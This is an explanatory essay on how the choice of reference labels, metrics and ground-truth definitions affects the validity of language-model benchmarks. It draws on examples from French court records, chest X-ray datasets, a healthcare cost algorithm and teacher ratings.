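# How the choice of labels affects the validity of language-model benchmarks

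## What a benchmark label is and why it matters

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, the programs that produce text in chatbots and similar systems. It consists of items (questions or documents), a recorded answer for each item, called its reference label, and a rule for comparing a model's answer with that label. Researchers run several models on the same items and publish each model's percentage of matches, usually as a measure of an ability such as mathematical reasoning or legal knowledge.

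Somebody chose each reference label, or chose the procedure that produced it, though many people call these labels "ground truth". A different choice could have given the same model a different score.

### One item, from source to score

On 25 November 2021, the second civil chamber of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, partly quashed a lower court's ruling. The decision is in Judilibre, the court's free public registry, which stores the text of each decision with structured metadata that the institution itself fills in, such as the date and the name of the court. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) turns records of this kind from several European registries into a benchmark. In one task, a model must identify the type of court that issued a French decision.

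Each record in the benchmark keeps the registry's own value, for example "Cour d'appel", and adds a shortened label: *cassation* for the highest court, *appel* for the courts of appeal, or *tribunal* for the courts below them. The 2021 decision has the label *cassation*. The model receives an instruction in French to determine the type of court, the three options, a request to answer in one word, and the first 6,000 characters of the decision. The scoring program converts the reply to lower case, strips accents and surrounding punctuation, and checks whether the result exactly matches one of the options. If it doesn't, the program takes the longest option that occurs inside the reply. A reply that contains no option counts as an error. If the model replies "Cassation.", the program converts this to *cassation*, which matches the label, and the model earns one point.

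Ovcharov excludes the 2021 decision from scoring because one version of the prompt uses it as a worked example. The scored set has 996 other decisions, 332 for each type of court. Without worked examples, nine models each answered between 987 and 995 of them correctly (99.1% to 99.9%).

### What lies between the target and the label

The target is the fact that the benchmark is meant to test, in this case the type of court that actually issued the decision. The reference label is the word *cassation* in a data file. The two will seldom differ for a question this simple, but nobody guarantees that they match. The Cour de cassation's *Conditions générales d'utilisation* (2022), the terms of use for Judilibre, described the registry's programming interface as a beta version and disclaimed the reliability and completeness of its data and metadata. The court also reserved the right to correct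 or delete any entry without notice, so labels copied from the registry one month can differ from its entries the next.

Ovcharov took the label from an official field. Having lawyers read the decisions instead costs far more and, on harder questions, introduces disagreement among them. The choice of source also affects coverage, the share of eligible items that have a usable reference label. In 2022 the Judilibre terms covered decisions of the Cour de cassation and of the civil, commercial and social chambers of the courts of appeal. Decisions of first-instance courts are being added in stages, according to the Portail e-Justice européen's *Jurisprudence nationale*, an official EU guide to national case law, while the administrative courts publish theirs on a separate site. A dispute with a French tax office before an administrative court therefore cannot become an item, and a score for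 "French court decisions" covers only one branch of the French courts. Ovcharov narrowed the pool further, to decisions from 2020 to 2026 with between 2,000 and 50,000 characters.

Another choice is granularity, or how finely the list of labels divides its subject. A list of three court types is coarse. A finer list could separate the general first-instance court from the commercial court and the labour court, and a model that scores 99% on the coarse list might do worse on the fine one. Mapping converts the registry's value to a label on the list. Mapping "Cour d'appel" to *appel* is straightforward, but the same task has six court types for Poland, and anyone who wants one list for both countries has to decide which Polish courts count as equivalent to which French ones. The last choice is the metric, the formula that turns matches and mismatches into a score.

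### Accuracy, majority baseline, kappa and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer equals the reference label:

accuracy = matching answers / all items

For the weakest model on the French task this is 987 / 996 = 0.991.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most frequent label:

majority baseline = items in the largest class / all items

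The baseline on the French task is 332 / 996 = 0.333, because Ovcharov sampled the three types of court equally. A sample in the registry's natural proportions would have a different baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret an accuracy score.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, builds a correction for chance into the score itself:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

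Here p_o is the observed agreement, which is the accuracy, and p_e is the agreement expected if the model gave its answers in the same proportions but without regard to the items. For each class, the share of items with that reference label is multiplied by the share of the model's answers that name the class, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

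Take two classes of equal size and a model with 96% accuracy. Let m be the share of its answers that name the first class. Then p_e = 0.5 × m + 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.5, whatever m is. So

κ = (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92

Ovcharov reports an accuracy of 96% and a kappa of 0.93 for a simple keyword search on two equal classes of Dutch documents. Chance alone would give 50% accuracy, so the search gained 46 of the remaining 50 points, which is a kappa of 0.92. The reported kappa is slightly higher because the unrounded accuracy is close to 96.5%. Ovcharov uses kappa as the main measure for comparing results across tasks and countries, since the number and balance of classes vary, and uses accuracy for comparing models on the same task in the same country.

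Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, however few items it has. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in the class that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Suppose a test has 95 appeal decisions and 5 decisions of the highest court, and a model gets 93 of the 95 and 3 of the 5 right. For appeal decisions, precision and recall are both 93/95, so F1 is 0.98. For the highest court, both are 3/5, so F1 is 0.60. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.79, although accuracy is 96%. The table compares this test with a balanced one on which the model gets 48 of 50 right in each class.

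| Measure | 50 and 50 items | 95 and 5 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Majority baseline | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

All four measures treat the reference labels as correct, and none of their formulas includes the target. If the registry lists the wrong court for a decision and the model names the right one, all four count the model's answer as wrong.

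### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of justifying claims based on test scores long before language models existed, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, developed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The committee distinguished four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, concurrent validity if they agree with another measure taken at about the same time, and content validity if its items are a fair sample of the subject. The fourth type, construct validity, concerns constructs, which are attributes that psychologists postulate to explain how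 people do on a test. It applies when testers interpret the score as a measure of an attribute that no agreed procedure defines.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating, but not the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat when they fail. More evidence can decide between the two explanations. In the example, ambition is unlikely because the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim.

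A validity threat is a rival explanation for a score, one that could hold even if the claim drawn from the score is false. The obvious threat in the French court task is that a decision of the Cour de cassation has the court's name at the top, so a model could reach 99% by copying it. This is a serious threat to the claim that the models understand how the French courts work, but not to the claim that they can sort French decisions by type of court. A score is therefore valid only relative to a particular claim, and the same labels can be good enough for one claim and useless for another.

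Cronbach and Meehl were also wary of the criterion, the measure psychologists check a test against, which corresponds to a benchmark's reference label. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that disagrees with such a rating may be no worse than the rating. They also cite the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, a psychologist whose test gave a child an IQ of 135 would keep the score even if three teachers called the child stupid, and would look for what had misled the teachers. Benchmark scoring does not include this kind of check by default, so a model's answer is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the label.

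*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The model is the test subject, its capability is the construct, the benchmark is the test, and the researchers' claim is the inference from the score. The paper follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that the other types of validity are all forms of evidence about the construct.

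They also tried this on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, by matching each question to ten real patient notes that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the patient cases. It scored 29% on cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, so its success on a question was almost useless for predicting its success on the matching cases. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54%) but higher on the cases (48%).

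The size of the gap is uncertain because these are old models, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and the notes came without answer options. The experiment does show that a claim based on an exam can be wrong even when the exam's answer key is entirely correct. The comparison also needed its own reference labels. The "correct" answer on a patient case was the drug or diagnosis in the physician's plan, which records what one doctor decided.

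### What benchmark designers do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest expert review of these questions. The team started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims its designers made. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but ask for more clarity where people treat it as a test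 of general logical reasoning.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reuse data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% include data that language models generated. The two groups overlap, since most benchmarks draw on more than one source. A new benchmark that reuses old items with their answers also reuses any errors in those answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists mistakes by human annotators among the things that distort scores, along with the choice of metric and contamination (a model seeing the test items during training). Kearns expects the flaws of individual benchmarks to average out to some extent when many benchmarks measure the same ability. This works for flaws that are independent of one another, but when several benchmarks share items and labels, averaging leaves the common errors in place.

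Exact match is by far the most common metric. In the review, 81.3% of benchmarks use it for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% use nothing else. It gives no partial credit, so a score is valid only if the recorded answer is correct and there is only one correct way to answer. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks report uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models. These would help readers judge small differences, but they account only for chance in the selection of items. For an accuracy of 99.1% on 996 items, the usual 95% margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way, and it stays practically the same whether all the labels are correct or one in fifty is wrong.

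Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers present evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. This standard was fairly lenient, since it included papers whose designers suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made comparisons with a human baseline (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%).

The review's percentages are also based on labels that people assigned. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement over 30 questions averaged a moderate 0.524, corrected for chance with a relative of Cohen's kappa. Whether a paper uses exact match is probably easier to judge than whether it offers evidence of validity, so the 81.3% deserves more trust than the 53.4%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

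Scoring methods have changed since those papers appeared. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. The share that scored answers against a stored reference or with a fixed metric fell from 72.6% in the first eight months of 2024 to 59.6% in the same months of 2026, while the share that used a language model as judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. Material written by models appeared in about half of the papers throughout. Wang's categories differ from those of Bean and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages cannot be read as a single trend. Wang used a language model to classify the papers and confirmed that 99 of a sample of 100 belonged in the collection, but this check did not cover whether the model had classified their scoring methods correctly.

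## Choosing what counts as ground truth

A label is wrong when it doesn't match its target. The target is easy to identify when the label records the type of a French court, but other targets are harder to define. Reference labels relate to the facts behind them in four main ways, and "wrong label" means something different in each.

### Four relations between a label and its target

Some records create the fact that a label describes. When a court dismisses a claim, for example, its ruling is the outcome, even if the judges misread the law. A label copied from the ruling can therefore be wrong only if a person or a program misread the ruling, attached it to the wrong item or chose the wrong category for it.

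More often, the record describes something that exists independently of it, as a radiologist's report describes a chest X-ray. The radiologist may misread the image, and whoever turns the report into a label may misread the report. Many registry fields are also reports of this kind. A ruling determines the outcome of a case, but the registry's "outcome" field is only a clerk's or a program's report of that ruling.

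Some targets, such as whether a teacher explained fractions well, can only be checked against expert judgement. A label for such a target is wrong if competent judges who applied the stated criteria carefully would reject it. This can happen when an annotator loses concentration or ignores the instructions. If careful judges still disagree, it is unclear what it would mean for either answer to be wrong.

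In other cases, a later event or an executable test determines the label. A company either files for bankruptcy within a year or doesn't, and a program either passes a set of tests or fails. Such a label is wrong if somebody recorded the event incorrectly or checked too early. If the tests are bad, a program can pass all of them and still not do its job, so it would be correct to label it "passes the tests" but not "works."

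Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, sort labels by whether they come from direct measurement, expert interpretation, agreement in a crowd, or synthetic data. They argue that every ground truth, even one that comes from an instrument, results from human decisions. For example, the compilers of a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images from before and after it formed. A recent crater in an area with no earlier image was therefore labelled "not fresh". That label is correct if the target is "formed between two of our images" but wrong if the target is "formed recently". People choose the definition, as Högberg and colleagues say, but once they have chosen it, a label can still be right or wrong.

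A well-known mushroom dataset takes its labels from a field guide. The dataset's compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. This rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but it is less suitable for an answer key, because a model that correctly answers "unknown" is marked wrong and later users cannot identify the affected items.

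### Pneumonia in the report, the image and the patient

The label "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray can mean that the radiologist reported pneumonia, that the image shows signs of it, or that the patient had the disease, as later tests and the course of the illness confirmed. These three findings can differ, because an early infection may not show on an X-ray and a shadow that looks like pneumonia may be something else.

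Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a woman who had an X-ray because of a cough. The report noted no definite sign of pneumonia, but a program extracted the label "pneumonia" from it for the dataset. Two radiologists looked at the image and saw nothing abnormal. The label therefore contradicts the report and, as far as the two radiologists could tell, the image. Neither the report nor the image can settle whether she later turned out to have pneumonia. In another case, the report mentions a small effusion (fluid around the lung) and the label is "effusion". One radiologist agreed and the other found no abnormality, so the label matches the report, but it is unclear whether it matches the image.

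Both cases come from a review of two large public datasets, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford. The two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. They recorded whether they agreed with each label and, if not, proposed another. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels on MIMIC-CXR, and with 49% and 50% on CheXpert. Agreement with the labels was highest for "no finding" (75% to 85%). For pneumonia, it ranged from 15% (3 of 20 images) to 45%.

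Using equal numbers of examples per label makes the datasets look worse than they are, because the unreliable labels are also among the rarer ones. Weighting the results by how often each label occurs in the paper's filtered version of the data raises agreement to roughly 70% on MIMIC-CXR and 55% on CheXpert, which is still poor for an answer key. The radiologists also knew which label they were judging, which, if it had any effect, probably increased agreement.

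Rafferty and Rajan attribute "a substantial component" of the apparent label noise to genuine differences between radiologists, but give no percentage. They base this on two radiologists who disagreed on 24 of the 120 MIMIC-CXR images and 23 of the 120 CheXpert images. In most of these cases, one accepted the disease label while the other saw no sign of the disease or could not make it out. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to image quality.

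Disagreement between the two radiologists cannot explain most of the problem, though, because both rejected the label on a further 30% to 43% of the images, depending on the dataset and on which of the paper's slightly inconsistent counts one uses. Where at least one radiologist had objected, the original report supported the objection in 61 of 71 cases for MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 for CheXpert. So even when the two disagreed about a CheXpert image, the report mostly supported the one who had rejected the label. The people who wrote the reports had often seen a side view and knew why the patient had come in, so the reports are not quite a third opinion on the same evidence. Still, the main cause seems to be the automatic extraction of labels from reports, which often misses a "no" in front of a disease.

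A benchmark meant to test diagnosis needs the third target, the patient's actual condition. Alaa and colleagues suggest using hospital records, in particular the standard diagnosis codes that doctors enter after seeing a patient. Such a code draws on much more evidence than one image, but it is often another expert judgement, like the physicians' plans in the MedQA experiment.

### Correct records and poor proxies

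Court rulings can be overturned, although they seem a safer source of labels because the ruling itself determines the outcome. The 2021 decision of the Cour de cassation described earlier, for example, partly quashed a lower court's ruling. Suppose a benchmark labels the lower court's ruling "claim upheld". If the question is what that court decided, the label stays correct. If the question is who won the case, the label was always provisional and may have become wrong on the day of the later decision. If the question is what the law requires, the ruling was only one court's expert judgement, and the later decision is evidence against it. Designers who take labels from rulings therefore have to state which question they mean and as of what date.

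A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Designers often cannot observe their target, so they use a proxy, something measurable that they expect to go along with it. A well-known case of a proxy failing predates today's language models and involves a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims.

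The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, since sicker people generally cost more and insurers record costs carefully. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it underestimated Black patients' health needs. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black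 patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%.

| Label for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
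|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although all three labels are defensible and each predictor does reasonably well on the other two outcomes. Checking the cost figures would not have revealed this difference, because the figures were correct. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

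Obermeyer and colleagues could find the flaw because they had a second, better measure of the target. More recent work tries to make the comparison with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, are enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But such a tool can only choose among outcomes that somebody has already recorded.

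### Expert ratings that hardly agree

When the target is a judgement of quality, there may be no better measure than human ratings. American schools regularly have observers rate their teachers, and the ratings can affect careers. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from about 300 classrooms in four school districts. The 63 raters had a background in mathematics, had passed a certification exam, and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. If selection and training were enough to guarantee good labels, these ratings should have been good.

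The correlation between two raters of the same lesson was around 0.3 for most of the 13 items on the rating form, and 0.27 for the quality of the teacher's explanations. Hardy then trained several small language models to predict the ratings from transcripts. The models' correlation with a randomly chosen rater was 0.46 on explanations and exceeded the correlation between two human raters on all 13 items, so by the usual standard the models were better than human experts.

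Part of the reason is arithmetic. If two raters correlate at 0.27 and their errors are independent, test theory implies that even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with a single rater at only

√0.27 ≈ 0.52

A second human rater falls well short of this ceiling because both ratings contain errors. A model trained on thousands of ratings by many people averages out much of the individual error, so it can predict one rater's scores better than another rater does, even without understanding teaching.

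Hardy's further checks suggest that on explanations it did not. One of them estimates how far a rating depends on the teacher and how far on the circumstances:

generalizability = teacher variance / (teacher variance + variance from lessons, parts of lessons, rater–teacher pairings and remaining error)

A value of 1 would mean that ratings always put teachers in the same order, whichever lesson and rater one picks. For explanations, the human ratings reached 0.15 and the models' ratings 0.00. Teachers have good and bad days, so rater error does not account for all of the low human figure. The models had found ways of speaking that go along with high ratings, but the 0.00 shows that these did not stay with a teacher from one lesson to the next. The problem does not affect every item, since the models did better than the humans on imprecise mathematical language (0.15 against 0.09).

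Hardy also examined ratings that other researchers had obtained by prompting GPT models without training them on the task. These ratings hardly correlated with the human ratings, and on average they were harsher on Black teachers than on White teachers. They date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. However, a stronger model scored against the same raters would still have the same upper limit on its score.

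High average accuracy across many raters can hide inaccurate individuals. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites Bergin and colleagues' study of 1,324 trained classroom evaluators, whose accuracy was high overall but varied considerably from person to person. In a benchmark with one rater per item, the accuracy of each label depends on the person who assigned it.

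### One answer or a distribution

Researchers disagree about what to do when competent annotators give different answers. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes such as lapses of attention. In one of its examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which could reasonably be read as yes or no. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. But in one influential study of whether one sentence follows from another, at least 20% of the data showed plausible variation.

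Benchmark designers have traditionally resolved disagreements between annotators by taking a majority vote, estimating the most likely true answer from each annotator's record of errors, having a senior expert decide, or dropping the item. This gives them the answer key they need for exact-match scoring and for ranking models. Users often need a single decision too. A moderator, for example, has to remove a comment or leave it up. Some disagreement also comes from annotators' slips, vague instructions or categories that are too fine, and preserving it would build these mistakes into the benchmark.

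Those who want to keep the distribution reply that a ranking needs a score, and a score does not need a single key. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A and 40% choose B. One model gives A a probability of 99%, and another gives it 60%. Under majority voting both models choose A and earn the same point. Cross-entropy, one of the measures Plank lists, compares the probabilities with the annotators' answers, and a lower value is better:

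- confident model: −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) = 1.85
- divided model: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) = 0.67

The second model has matched the annotators exactly, and 0.67 is the best possible score on this item. Averaging these scores over all items ranks models as easily as accuracy does, though the ranking may differ. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz (2026) tested two families of models on social media posts and kept the individual annotations. The larger models tended to do best where annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed. A benchmark limited to items with a consensus would not have shown this and, Ruiz argues, could overstate what the models can do.

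Defenders of a single label reasonably object that the distribution of labels depends on who the annotators were. A different group might split 40 to 60. With only a few annotators, the recorded distribution is mostly due to chance. Three people, for example, can produce only four splits between two answers. The distribution includes both sincere disagreements and mistakes, so a model gets credit for reproducing the mistakes. Plank concedes that the problem of separating errors from real variation is unsolved.

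However, small panels are just as bad for majority voting. If 60% of all qualified annotators would choose A, a panel of three will still have a majority for B about 35% of the time. Panels of this size are common. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) evaluates an AI tutor with a median of three raters per response and reports the majority vote for responses with at least three ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.36 for the tutor and 0.33 for the comparison model, so the majority votes make the results look more settled than they are.

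Designers can resolve much of the dispute by stating what the labels should measure. If they should measure the patient's condition, two radiologists who disagree cannot both be right. Their disagreement reflects how hard the image is to read, and a later test can replace their labels. That is a reason to mark the finding as uncertain, as CheXpert does, rather than force a "yes" or "no". If the labels should measure how people understand a reply, people's answers are all the evidence there is, and their disagreement is part of the correct answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explicitly targets the recorded distribution of human answers and distinguishes this from the search for one hidden true label.

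The classroom ratings fall in between. When Hardy corrected for measurement error, the correlation between raters rose to 1.0 on the four items examined most closely, which Hardy takes to mean that infinitely many experts would converge on the same score. That would favour a single label based on far more raters. But Hardy warns that a corrected correlation of 1.0 does not prove perfect agreement, because it can arise when errors are not random, such as when raters share a prejudice. More raters of the same kind would then converge on the wrong score.

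Plank's most practical request is that designers publish each annotator's answer alongside the answer key, even if only for a small part of the data. Readers can't recover the individual answers from a majority vote.

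## How wrong labels change a reported accuracy

When a label is wrong, a model can lose a point for a correct answer or gain one for an incorrect answer that matches the label. The reported accuracy depends on how often each happens, not just on how many labels are wrong.

### Random label errors

The simplest case assumes that label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. Let A be the model's true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels and K the number of classes. An answer can match its label in two ways. Both can be correct, which happens on A(1 − e) of the items, or both can be wrong in the same way. Both are wrong on (1 − A)e of the items, and if errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, they coincide on one in K − 1 of these. So

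observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e / (K − 1)

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so two errors always coincide. If 5% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 98% score

- 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905
- 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

Both scores are too low, and the better model's lead has shrunk from 3 points to 2.7. Random errors multiply the expected gap between any two models by 1 − eK/(K − 1), which is 0.9 here. These errors don't change the expected ranking unless the labels are worse than random guesses, but they make the ranking harder to detect. If each model answered its own sample of items, the benchmark would need about 2.7 times as many items as it would with correct labels to show the difference with the same confidence.

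The effect on error counts is larger. Per 100 items, the better model makes 2 errors but appears to make 6.8. Of those apparent errors, 4.9 (72%) are correct answers that the key marks wrong, so anyone who studies them to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be studying mistakes in the key. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the proportion is only 17%, so the same key becomes less useful as models improve.

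### Errors that models avoid or copy

Real label errors are rarely independent of the model's errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels are wrong, and that two models each answer 81 of the 90 correctly labelled items correctly. The first model also answers all 10 mislabelled items correctly, while the second gives the same wrong answer as the key on all 10. The first model's reported accuracy is then 81% when its true accuracy is 91%, and the second's is 91% when its true accuracy is 81%.

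| | Model that avoids the label errors | Model that copies them |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 correctly labelled items | 81 | 81 |
| Right on the 10 mislabelled items | 10 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 91% | 81% |
| Matches with the key | 81 + 0 | 81 + 10 |
| Observed accuracy | 81% | 91% |

The key puts the worse model 10 points ahead. The example is extreme, but a simple formula covers the cases in between. Let a be the share of mislabelled items that a model answers correctly, and c the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. True and observed accuracy agree on the correctly labelled items, so the whole difference comes from the others:

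observed accuracy − true accuracy = e × (c − a)

A score can therefore be off by at most e in either direction, and the gap between two models can be off by at most 2e. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model must lead by more than 10 points for us to be sure it is more accurate, unless we know more about the errors.

Good models usually lose points on mislabelled items. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong labels in the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two answers. When a language model acting as arbitrator confirmed that a label was wrong, models trained to follow human preferences chose the other answer, which was the correct one, 73% to 83% of the time. Each percentage point of such errors therefore lowers these models' scores by about half a point. The true loss may be smaller,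 because the arbitrator could favour the same answers as the tested models.

Wrong labels can also raise a model's reported accuracy, for example if the model trained on the benchmark's items or on the source the designers copied them from. The risk is greater when a language model produced the labels, because the tested models may make the same mistakes.

### Rare classes and unequal groups

Label errors distort some measures much more than others when one class is rare. In medicine, prevalence is the share of patients who have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative.

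Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated what happens when a language model extracts the reference labels from radiology reports. Their simulated dataset has 10,000 patients. At a prevalence of 10%, 1,000 of them are sick. Suppose the labeler finds all of these but has a specificity of 90%, so it also labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as sick. The key now lists 1,900 sick patients. A perfect diagnostic model identifies the 1,000 who really are sick, and its observed sensitivity is

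1,000 / 1,900 = 53%

With a specificity of 95%, the labeler adds only 450 false cases, and the perfect model's observed sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,450 = 69%. The paper's abstract reports the 53% for a specificity of 95%, but its results section reports it for 90%. The arithmetic shows that the results section is right.

The table extends the calculation to the other prevalences in the simulation. The diagnostic model is perfect throughout, and the labeler never misses a sick patient.

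| Prevalence | Observed sensitivity, labeler specificity 95% | Observed sensitivity, labeler specificity 90% | Observed accuracy, labeler specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 53% | 91% |
| 30% | 90% | 81% | 93% |
| 70% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The 900 false cases have little effect on accuracy because they are only 9% of all patients. They have a large effect on sensitivity, which is calculated only from the patients the key lists as sick, because they make up almost half of that group. At a prevalence of 90%, specificity is distorted instead. If a labeler misses 10% of the sick patients, the perfect model's measured specificity is only 53%.

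These figures assume that the labeler's errors are independent of the model's, which always holds for a perfect model because it makes no errors. For imperfect models, Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated results for the best and worst possible overlap between the two sets of errors. The range of measured sensitivity was widest at a prevalence of 10% with a labeler of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In that case, a model whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 95% could have a measured sensitivity anywhere from 63% to 100%. Independent errors would give about 65%, close to the worst case. A model that shares the labeler's errors can therefore score higher than a more accurate model that doesn't.

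The table also shows why equally good labelers can distort a model's results more for one group than for another. Suppose two hospitals use the same labeler, with a specificity of 90% at both, but 10% of patients have the disease at the first and 70% at the second. The perfect model appears to find 53% of the sick patients at the first hospital and 96% at the second. An analyst could easily conclude that the model fails on the first hospital's patients. A legal benchmark that compares countries faces the same problem if an outcome is rare in one country and common in another.

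A related formula applies when researchers compare how often something happens in two groups. Let p be the true share of positives in a group, α the labeler's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the error in the measured share as

α(1 − p) − βp

If both error rates are 10%, the labeler reports a true share of 10% as 18%, a true share of 50% as 50%, and a true share of 90% as 82%. A true difference of 80 points between two groups would therefore appear as 64 points, even though the labeler has the same error rates in both groups.

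Error rates can also differ between groups. Crayton asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to detect answers that treated them as real. The scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 over 288 responses, which most researchers would accept. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt, although the groups were small enough for this spread to be chance. In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed that a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of false claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. When a separate language model rated the same responses, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. No human rated the responses, so the second figure isn't ground truth either, but whether there was an effect to report clearly depended on the choice of scorer.

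### Correcting the score with a human-labelled sample

If researchers know how often a measuring instrument is wrong, they can sometimes correct the total without finding the individual errors. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published such a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Evaluators now apply it to language models that judge whether each answer is right or wrong.

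Let θ be the tested model's true accuracy and p the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The accepted answers consist of right answers that the judge recognised and wrong ones that it let through:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

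θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

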